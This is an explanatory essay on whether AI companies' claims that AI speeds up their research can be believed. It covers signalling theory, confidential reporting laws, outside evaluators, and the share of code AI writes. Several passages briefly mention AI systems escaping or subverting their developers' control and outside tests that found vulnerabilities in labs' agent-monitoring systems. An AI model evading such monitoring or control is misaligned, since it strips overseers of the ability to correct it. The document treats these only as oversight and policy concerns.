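The owners do best by telling the truth whether demand is high or low. When demand is high, they would lose more by selling a large share cheaply, so they accept a more aggressive competitor. When demand is low, keeping the competitor's output down matters more to them.

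This works only if the company needs to raise between about 228 and 395. If it needs less, it would always report low demand, because the competitor matters more than the share price. If it needs more, it would always report high demand. Within those limits, the more money the company needs, the higher demand must be before it reports high demand. A high report then covers a narrower range and is more informative to listeners, while a low report is less informative.

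Gigler's model concerns demand that both companies share, so it applies better to a speedup available to any laboratory than to one laboratory's private advantage. If the model applies, readers should take an unchecked figure, such as 8 times as much code, as a sign that the speedup is large, not as a measurement of it. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" already gives a range rather than an exact figure.

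Evans and Sridharan (2002), in *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms*, likewise find that a manager can be truthful when the wish to impress investors balances the wish to discourage competitors. Higher proprietary costs can then make a company's statements more credible and more frequent. If the pressure from competitors is very strong, however, the company may understate how well it is doing.

A claim can be credible even with a single audience. Rahman also describes a model by Phillip Stocken in which a manager repeatedly makes claims to the same investors, who compare each claim with later financial reports. If those reports are informative enough and the manager cares enough about the future, the manager tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of their model.

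### Do people behave this way?

Battaglini and Makarov tested all five cases with 48 Princeton students in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010). One student saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent a message, which could be a lie. In the first part, one other student received the message and chose an action. In the second, two students received the same message. In the mutual discipline game, a lie that both receivers believed gained the sender 10 points through one receiver and lost 20 through the other.

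The table shows how often senders told the truth. A figure near 50% means that the message carried almost no information.

| Case | To each receiver alone | To both in public | Theory for public talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% and 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |
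| No communication | 72% and 63% | 56% | 50% |

Senders were much more honest in public under mutual discipline, as the theory predicts. Subversion was weaker than predicted, since most senders still told the truth.

The students who received the messages were less reliable. Under mutual discipline they acted on the public message more than 90% of the time, but they had also trusted over 80% of the nearly worthless private messages in the same games. Under one-sided discipline, the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's acted on the message only 17% of the time, although 92% of the messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these students looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver. These mistakes tended to disappear with experience. A regulator could make the same mistake by dismissing a company's claim without considering whether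 investors are keeping the company honest.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that public communication made senders more honest, but by much less than theory predicts. Li and Peeters (2016), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, gave an established company a reason to understate demand to two possible entrants. The messages were more truthful than predicted and the entrants learned from them, but their entry decisions were no better than they could have been without communication.

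### Are the warnings advertising?

AI companies often announce fast progress and warn of its dangers at the same time, as Anthropic did in its June 2026 essay. The warnings could make the speedup claims more credible if they bring regulation, but many critics think the warnings are part of the sales pitch.

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn that AI could wipe out humanity are really presenting their own work as supremely important and worthy of unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise says that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. Serazio (2026) makes a similar charge in the business press, writing in Fortune that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*).

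In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accuses Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, among others, of "criti-hype", the use of exaggerated self-criticism to promote a technology. Coxon is a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI will wipe out humanity, and Hubinger leads alignment science there. The charge is less convincing against Coxon, since someone who has just quit a company has less reason to promote it.

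Rivals make the accusation too. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Anthropic for warning about Claude Mythos's hacking abilities while offering the model to a few organisations. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared this to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. In his account, the warning was meant to persuade customers rather than investors. Yet the same month Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were "justified", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

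Calls to slow down meet similar suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that Anthropic wants to slow down and thinks a slowdown is impossible anyway. Other sceptics think the calls are a strategy to draw regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while Anthropic keeps racing to build it.

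One reply is that warnings invite costly rules, so a company that only wanted to impress investors could publish its speedup and leave out the danger. This argument from mutual discipline works only if regulators' response would make exaggeration unprofitable.

### What the reply needs

The reply holds only if the threat of regulation is real. In the worked example, a slow company gains 3 from investors by claiming to be fast and loses 4 if regulators act. If the chance that they act is only 50%, the expected loss is 2, so the company still gains by exaggerating. The chance would have to be at least 75% to keep it honest. None of the three main bills before Congress is law, so an AI company has reason to discount the threat heavily.

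A company might even disclose information to avoid regulation. Suijs and Wielhouwer find that both managers and investors may prefer this when investment risk is low. If warnings and published figures reassure legislators, they reduce the risk of regulation that was supposed to make the company's claims credible.

A warning can also make regulators more likely to act. Suppose it raises the chance from 50% to 80%. A slow company that exaggerates and warns now expects to lose 0.2, while a fast company that warns still expects to gain 2.6, so the warning has made the speedup claim credible. But suppose the critics are right that the warning also impresses investors, and it adds 1 to what they pay either type. The slow company then gains 0.8, and the claim is no longer credible. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a warning does more to increase an exaggerating company's expected loss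 from regulation or the amount investors pay it.

A warning that changes the odds in this way is no longer cheap talk, because giving it directly harms the speaker. Farrell and Gibbons make the same point about accounting methods. A company that reports higher profits to please investors may owe more tax, because the tax depends on the reported figure, not on what the tax authority believes.

The cost, relative to what a company gains from investors, must also be higher for a company that exaggerates than for an honest one. If investors reward fast and slow companies equally, the slow one must face a higher cost in absolute terms. This is plausible when rules require expensive safeguards from any company claiming to be fast. A slow company may have less revenue to pay for them, and would be protecting against dangers its models don't pose.

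Other rules would have the opposite effect. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, hurts a fast company but hardly affects a slow one. If such a limit cost the fast company 6 and the slow one 1, claiming to be fast would lose the fast company 1 and gain the slow one 2, so nobody should believe the claim. A regulator that tested companies before acting would also remove the deterrent to false claims, since it would find that the slow company was slow and leave it alone. Publishing the test results would solve this problem by letting others check the claim.

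The conditions for the reply look weak at present, because binding rules are uncertain and the rewards from investors are large. Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic's June essay came days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and soon after a funding round valued it at close to $1 trillion. A warning published alongside a speedup figure should therefore do little by itself to make the figure more believable.

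The figure may still be true. When talk is uninformative, fast companies say the same thing as slow ones, so a warning can be both profitable and correct. Jones wrote in October that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. METR's November assessment is evidence that the acceleration is real and probably due mostly to AI, though it doesn't show AI building its successors without people.

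## Telling regulators in confidence what the public does not see

A public warning reaches investors, rivals and officials at the same time. A company can instead tell officials privately how its research is going, and several laws now require reports that the public never sees.

If a company reports to regulators in confidence, rivals can't respond because they haven't read the report. In the earlier example, a company that published a figure lost 4 units of value through rivals and 3 through regulators. With a confidential report, it would lose only the 3. But confidentiality also lets the company tell regulators one thing and investors another.

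### One message becomes two

In the two-audience example based on Farrell and Gibbons, a public claim to be fast was believable because only a fast company came out ahead by making it. A fast company gained 5 from investors and lost 3 to regulators, while a slow one gained 3 and lost 4. A confidential channel to regulators separates the audiences again, so both fast and slow companies tell investors they are fast and regulators they are slow, and neither audience learns anything.

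Regulators can solve their half of the problem by checking reports and punishing false ones. A fast company saves 3 by reporting "slow". If regulators catch it, it loses that 3 and also pays a fine. When regulators check a quarter of reports, the fine must be at least 9 to keep the company honest. When they check half, a fine of 3 is enough.

These checks don't help investors if the results stay secret. Officials who already know a company is slow won't regulate it because of a boast to investors, so the company can boast without losing anything.

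| Arrangement | What regulators learn | What investors learn |
|---|---|---|
| One public statement | The truth | The truth |
| Separate statements, no checks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Officials check every report and keep the results secret | The truth | Nothing |
| Officials check every report and publish the results | The truth | The truth |

A confidential channel that works well for regulators can make unchecked public claims less believable. This doesn't apply to figures that a company can prove. As in Wagenhofer's model, once the regulator has such a figure, the company has one less reason to hide it from investors.

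Officials could also restore the discipline without auditing anyone, by acting on the more alarming of a company's two statements. A slow company that boasted to investors would again gain 3 and lose 4. But this only works if the statements are comparable. A company that gives investors its code share and gives officials a summary of catastrophic risks hasn't contradicted itself, because the two documents cover different things.

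### Combining public and private messages

Companies can communicate both publicly and privately. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, study a sender who can do both. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each of two listeners chooses a response. The sender wants both responses to equal the number. A listener with a bias of ¼ wants a response ¼ higher than the number.

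In private, the sender can tell each listener only as much as if the other didn't exist. In public, the sender in effect faces one listener with the average of the two biases. The most informative outcomes are:

| Biases of the two listeners | Private messages | One public message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and ½ | The first learns the number, the second nothing | Neither learns anything |
| −½ and ½ | Neither learns anything | Both learn the number |
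| 0 and ¼ | The first learns the number, the second nothing | Both learn whether it is above ¾ |

The second row is another case of mutual discipline. In the third, the sender can do better by combining public and private messages. It announces publicly whether the number is above or below about 0.73 and, if it is above, privately tells the first listener the exact number. Goltsman and Pavlov measure the sender's loss by the squared distance between the responses and the number. The average loss is 0.129 with this combination, 0.135 with public messages alone and 0.146 with private messages alone.

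The public message is believable because the sender tells the first listener nothing more after saying "below". The second listener overreacts, which tempts the sender to say "below" too often, but doing so means giving up the chance to inform the first listener, whose interests match the sender's. If the sender always told the first listener the exact number, the public message would matter only to the second, who couldn't believe it.

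For an AI company, the number could be how much oversight its research needs, with an evaluator it trusts as the first listener and a legislature that tends to overreact as the second. Anthropic's safety policy is similar, since crossing the threshold for automated research can oblige the company to show an outside reviewer a nearly complete risk report. But in the model the sender wants to inform the first listener, whereas a company that regards the review as a burden has one more reason to say it is below the threshold.

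The model applies only to companies that want the response to match the facts, not to those that simply want the highest share price. Goltsman and Pavlov also found no case in Farrell and Gibbons' simpler model where combining public and private messages worked better than using either alone. The benefit of combining them seems to depend on being able to reveal part of the truth.

### California's confidential summaries

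The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created one of the first such channels for AI. It covers developers that have passed its training-compute threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

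Internal use includes AI research done by AI, but the law asks about danger, not speed. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
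- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

A company whose research had doubled in speed wouldn't have to mention the doubling unless its own assessment linked it to one of these.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the state will publish annual anonymized reports on safety incidents and employee disclosures, but the law doesn't require one on the summaries. The law also lets officials share incident reports and employee disclosures with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but it has no similar provision for the summaries.

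SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, public or not, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to file summaries. If one unit in the worked example were worth $1 billion, a $1 million fine would keep a fast company honest only if officials checked more than 99.9% of reports, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit the summaries.

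Employees provide another check. SB 53 protects those who assess or manage the risk of safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company has broken the law. They need only have reasonable cause to believe it. If a company files a misleading summary, employees who know what it left out could therefore report it.

The redaction rules apply to documents that companies publish. A company may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

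### Europe, New York and Congress

The EU's code of practice gives officials more detail than it gives the public. Companies that sign it send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full report on each of their most powerful models by the time they release it. They publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave sensitive commercial information out of it. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider. But because the report isn't due until release, officials may receive it months after a company starts using the model in its own research.

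The EU's penalties are also much larger. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The Attorney General will be able to sue over missing reports or false statements and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

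Among the federal proposals, the Whitesides bill and the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation deal most directly with automated research. Existing law would already give companies' reports under these proposals some protection. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime. But the exemption doesn't let an agency withhold information from Congress, so legislators could still obtain a company's figures. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can face up to five years in prison, which may be a stronger deterrent than fining the company $1 million.

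| Channel | Who receives what, and when | AI-run research | What stays secret | Maximum penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's emergency office; risk summaries, normally every three months | Only as a source of catastrophic risk | The summary | $1 million per violation |
| EU code | AI Office; a full model report by release | Yes, as a capability to consider | Most of the report | 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading answers to formal requests |
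| RAISE Act | New York officials; incidents within 72 hours | Only if it leads to an incident | Trade secrets | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whitesides bill (proposed) | Federal evaluators; internal measures on request | Yes | Commercial secrets, under existing law | Five years in prison, under existing law |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Federal government; quarterly, with material changes in four business days | Yes | The reports | Five years in prison, under existing law |

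Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on automated AI research. They suggest starting with four measures: how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts its developers' control, how companies divide their computing power, and capital's share of research spending. None of these is a speedup claim, and companies would hardly want to publish the last two. A confidential channel may therefore be most useful for facts that companies would otherwise keep private.

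### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working inside a company can check what regulators usually have to take on trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all safety-relevant information because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

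Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic had stronger rights over some earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let the company veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Yet in November, under terms more favorable to METR, Anthropic redacted heavily.

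The likely reason is that the first review contained much less to remove. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight, whereas the November assessment drew on extensive internal data. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, since a review needs few redactions if the evaluator saw little internal material.

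Outsiders with access to a company's systems can find problems that a written summary would miss. METR describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. But METR can't fine a company or order it to stop, and California's officials, who can go to court, see only a summary. A regulator could therefore ask the evaluator to confirm what the company reports in confidence.

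### Capture, leaks and the missing public check

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may go easy on it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and by August it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still needs Anthropic's permission for access, and an evaluator whose findings embarrass the company may not be invited back. Using several evaluators limits the damage one lenient evaluator can do, though less so when the company picks all of them. Regulators who rely on companies for information face a similar problem.

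If a confidential disclosure leaked, rivals could learn what the company had tried to keep from them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Every additional evaluator or agency that holds a company's secrets gives attackers another target. But a company that fears a leak also has more reason to tell officials and investors the same thing.

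The hardest objection to answer is that the public can't check a confidential judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would then need to trust the evaluators' honesty but not their judgment. Open evidence would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

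Cotra also argues that companies find it very hard to share details privately with competitors, so public reports are the main way they learn from each other how to train and monitor models safely. This conflicts with Anthropic's case for secrecy, but both arguments can be right, because a rival can learn how to make models safer from one part of a report and how to speed up research from another. An evaluator could publish the safety details in full and redact only those that would speed up a rival's research. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

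An evaluator can partly remedy this by telling readers when a company has redacted something, as METR did in November. It could go further and judge whether the company was right to leave evidence out, which METR did not do when it reviewed Anthropic's February report.

A redaction notice helps less when companies often have good reasons to redact. Suppose 50 of 100 evaluations find evidence that a company has crossed a threshold, and 60 of the 100 contain genuine trade secrets, 30 in each group. If companies redact all the secrets and also hide the other 20 findings of a crossing, readers see 80 redacted reports, 50 of which found a crossing. The notice then raises the chance of a crossing from 50% to only 62.5%. If there were no genuine secrets, it would raise the chance to 100%. The evaluator's freedom to state its own conclusion therefore matters more than the notice.

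Another remedy is to publish totals for the whole industry. Chan and colleagues suggest this for government reporting, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to combine assessments of individual companies into a public, industry-wide assessment. The public would learn how fast AI research was speeding up overall, without learning which company was ahead.

With so few frontier companies, rivals can still learn something from an average. If the reported average acceleration factor across four companies is 1.8, a company that knows its own factor is 1.5 can work out that the other three average 1.9. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. Investors also can't use an average to check whether a particular company's public claim is true, so it does nothing to stop a slow company from claiming to be fast.

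## Why executives quote the share of code written by AI

Investors don't see what companies report in confidence, and much of what they hear about AI inside these companies comes from executives. Many executives quote the share of code that AI writes.

Google was early to quote the share of its code written by AI. On an earnings call in October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. He added, as quoted in Futurism, "This helps our engineers do more and move faster." McKenna (2024) noted in Fortune that some people were accusing technology companies of promoting their AI spending without reporting any tangible effect on productivity. In February 2026, Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, put the share at about half, and Computer Weekly quotes her saying almost the same thing about engineers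 moving faster. The share had roughly doubled in fifteen months, but neither executive said how much faster the engineers had become.

At Google's cloud conference in April, Pichai gave his next figure, saying that AI generated 75% of the company's new code (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) adds that Meta was aiming for similar levels by mid-year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the change without giving a percentage in an interview relayed by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site.

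| Date | Speaker and occasion | Claim | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google, earnings call | "more than a quarter of all new code" | New code that engineers accepted |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic, Council on Foreign Relations | Forecast of 90% in three to six months, and essentially all code in twelve | Code in general |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft, Meta's LlamaCon | 20–30% | Code in Microsoft's repositories |
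| January 2026 | Head of Claude Code, Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" | The company's code |
| February 2026 | Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet, earnings call | "About 50% of our code is written by coding agents" | Code that engineers then review |
| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai, Google's cloud conference | 75%, "AI-generated and approved by engineers" | New code |
| By April 2026 | Snap | 65% | New code |
| 2026 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, interview | "Nobody really edits code all the time anymore" | Nothing |
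| June 2026 | Anthropic, essay | More than 80% | Code merged into its codebase |

### What counts as code

Most of these speakers didn't say whether they were counting characters, lines or whole changes. In June 2024, Google's engineers reported that AI completed 50% of code characters. They divided the characters accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and typed characters, leaving out pasted text. Pichai's figure four months later was about half that, so he was presumably counting something else.

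Whether a company counts pasted lines can make a large difference to the AI share. Suppose AI writes 60 of 100 new lines, and an engineer types 15 and pastes the other 25. The AI share is 60% if the company counts all new lines, but 80% if it leaves out the pasted ones.

Nadella and Ashkenazi almost certainly meant new code, though they seemed to be describing all of their companies' code, including code from years ago. If a company has 100 million lines of code and adds 10 million a year, and AI writes 30% of the new lines for two years, AI will have written 5% of the total.

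Meta's target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed, so it measured code share only indirectly. If all engineers commit equal amounts and the other 35% don't use AI, Meta could meet this target with AI involved in only about 49% of its code.

### How the forecasts turned out

Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. He was wrong about the industry as a whole. Google's share was about 50% that autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed in 2025.

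The forecast was closer for Anthropic itself, but by the company's published figures it still came true late. AI's share of merged code was a little over 80% in May 2026. Its share of code contributions was above 90% in September, a year after the deadline, according to a securities filing in October. The January claim of "pretty much 100%" is hard to reconcile with the lower May figure unless it also counted scripts and experimental code, as the June estimate from Anthropic's leaders did.

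Even an accurate forecast of code share would have been a poor guide to speed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that checked the forecast, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. In February 2026, Amodei put the total speedup from coding models at only 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

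Meta's target was due in mid-2026, and it's unclear whether the company met it.

### From code share to speedup

By Amdahl's law, if coding takes 40% of the time needed for a research result and AI makes coding five times as fast, the total time falls by 32% and results arrive about 1.5 times as fast.

A code share of 80% would produce this speedup only if AI-written code took none of the engineers' time. In practice, engineers have to explain what they want and check the result. The table shows the overall speedup for different amounts of this work, assuming the total amount of code stays the same and every line would take equally long to write by hand.

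| Human time per AI-written line, compared with writing it by hand | 50% code share | 80% code share | 100% code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| A quarter | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| Half | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| The same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A quarter more | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

An 80% share could therefore mean anything from a speedup of nearly half to a slight slowdown. If engineers spend half as long on each AI-written line as they would writing it themselves, halving their time per AI-written line again would save more time than raising the AI share to 100%.

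The speedup is smaller if AI mostly writes the easy code. If the 80% of lines it writes would have taken only half of the coding time, the speedup can't exceed 1.25x.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean that AI research is much faster. Six months after Pichai claimed that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. The comparison isn't exact, because the 75% covers all of Google's new code, most of which probably has nothing to do with AI research.

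The value of AI-written code also depends on its quality. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic considered Claude's code somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025 and roughly equal by June 2026. The same share of AI-written code would have been worth less in 2025 if engineers had to spend more time fixing it.

### What eight times as much code implies

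The table above assumes a fixed amount of code, but AI can also lead researchers to write much more of it. Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code per person captures this increase. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to convert that figure into uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps researchers as much as doing everything twice as fast would.

Researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their other work, even if coding took no time at all. If each result still needed the same amount of code, they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code must therefore mean that they are using more code per result, for example by running experiments that would once have taken too long to program.

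Kwa first uses Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula, in which uplift equals *M*^β. *M* is the factor by which code increases, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is √8, or about 2.8, even if AI speeds up only coding.

The more general version adds σ, which measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. If AI makes an hour of coding *g* times as productive, then

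uplift = [β*g*^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / uplift^(σ−1)

With β at 0.5 and σ at 2, the first equation becomes uplift = (*g* + 1)/2. Setting *M* to 8 in the second then gives *g*² = 4*g* + 4, so *g* is about 4.8 and uplift about 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are similar:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
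| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects offset each other. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, people produce eight times as much code only when coding has become extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. If it is a good substitute, people shift their time into coding, so they can produce eight times as much with a much smaller gain in output per hour. The offset is nearly exact at *M* = 8 partly by coincidence, since the first-order effect of σ disappears when *M* is about 7.4.

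The estimate depends much more on β, the share of researchers' time that coding used to take, which Kwa sets at 0.5 despite substantial uncertainty. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 2.3 if that share was 40%, and exactly 2 if it was one third. The claim that uplift exceeds 2 therefore holds only if the share was above one third.

Kwa also considers whether the extra code is as useful as the old. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the estimated uplift is about 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Data from an earlier METR trial suggested 1.83 times as many, though that estimate is based on only ten developers. Adjusting for this as well lowers the uplift to 1.84 to 2.08.

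Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks the problems are more serious. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush also objects to drawing such a large conclusion from one measure. Chan and colleagues say that no single measure tracks the automation of AI research perfectly.

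Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times that spring. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so AI's tendency to write longer code probably explains little of it. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about length, but it doesn't show that the extra code is useful. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but software releases far less.

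Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. An uplift above 2 seems plausible, but the code count alone can't establish it.

### How much uplift would double AI progress?

Anthropic first reported the survey's 4x productivity figure in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the company should have explained what the figure meant. Staff could be 4 times as fast at their current tasks even if AI were worth much less than having everyone work 4 times as fast, since they may be doing some of those tasks only because AI makes them easy.

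Redwood's own guess at the uplift was about 1.55, given with low confidence. If the true figure were 4, it would expect AI to automate coding fully in about 1.3 years instead of 4. It also calculates what an uplift of 4 would do to overall progress:

1. Research depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. Redwood gives labour a weight of 0.55, so research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15.
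2. Research produces about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs produce the rest.
3. Overall progress therefore speeds up by ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75.

Redwood also considers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give 1.3 and 2.1. So the same uplift could put Anthropic well below a doubling or slightly above it.

Estimates of the uplift needed to double progress vary even more:

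| Source | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | About 5 |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, according to Redwood | About 8 |
| Cotra | About 10 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 |

Kwa's figure is lower than Redwood's because it covers only research, not the contribution of larger training runs. Anthropic said the uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood doubts this unless the survey mostly captured vague impressions and its figure of 4 corresponded to a much smaller real uplift.

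### Developers' own estimates

The best-known reason to distrust such surveys is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with AI, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic. The models used in the trial are also long out of date, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps now.

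METR couldn't simply repeat the trial in 2026 because too many developers wanted to keep using AI. This suggests they found AI useful, but it also removes the comparison with people working without it.

METR (2026) used a cheaper alternative, analysing 5,305 records of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures cover only tasks where people chose to use AI, so they don't show how much faster the staff worked overall.

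In a later survey, respondents told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group it studied, perhaps because they knew developers had previously overestimated the benefits.

### Why the measure suits several audiences

The share of code written by AI is a convenient figure for executives to quote. Investors can take it as a sign of progress, and it advertises the coding tools that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI sell to customers. Quoting it reveals nothing to rivals about a company's methods and meets none of the regulatory triggers described earlier.

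Executives may not choose the measure for these reasons. Companies can calculate code share from their software records, while estimating uplift requires guessing what would have happened without AI. Executives may also copy each other or simply answer questions. Nadella gave Microsoft's figure after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked him for it on stage.

Google gave its figures on two earnings calls and at an event for cloud customers. This is weak evidence that executives chose the measure with investors and customers in mind, because they often speak at such events anyway.

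There is less evidence that executives are trying to avoid regulators' attention. Anthropic also publishes figures on uplift and on how much research Claude leads, which are closer to what regulators would want to know. OpenAI reports lines of code changed alongside its research experiments and a capability index. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) gave no code share but said that one Chrome browser team was on track to finish two years' work in three months. An executive worried about alarming regulators might have avoided such an example, although it concerned a browser and not AI research.

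Many speakers who quote the share of code written by AI don't say what they counted, though they could name the unit in a few words. Ease of counting doesn't explain the omission. Leaving the unit out makes a high figure harder to challenge, but it may just be how people talk on stage.

By October, Pichai was saying that the share of code written by AI was no longer relevant and that Google now tracked productivity and quality, according to Fraga (2026) in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. Once the share has reached 75%, further increases can do little to impress investors, and managers learn less from it about what is changing. Convenience and the appeal to investors and customers are therefore enough to explain why executives quote the share, without assuming any plan to mislead regulators.

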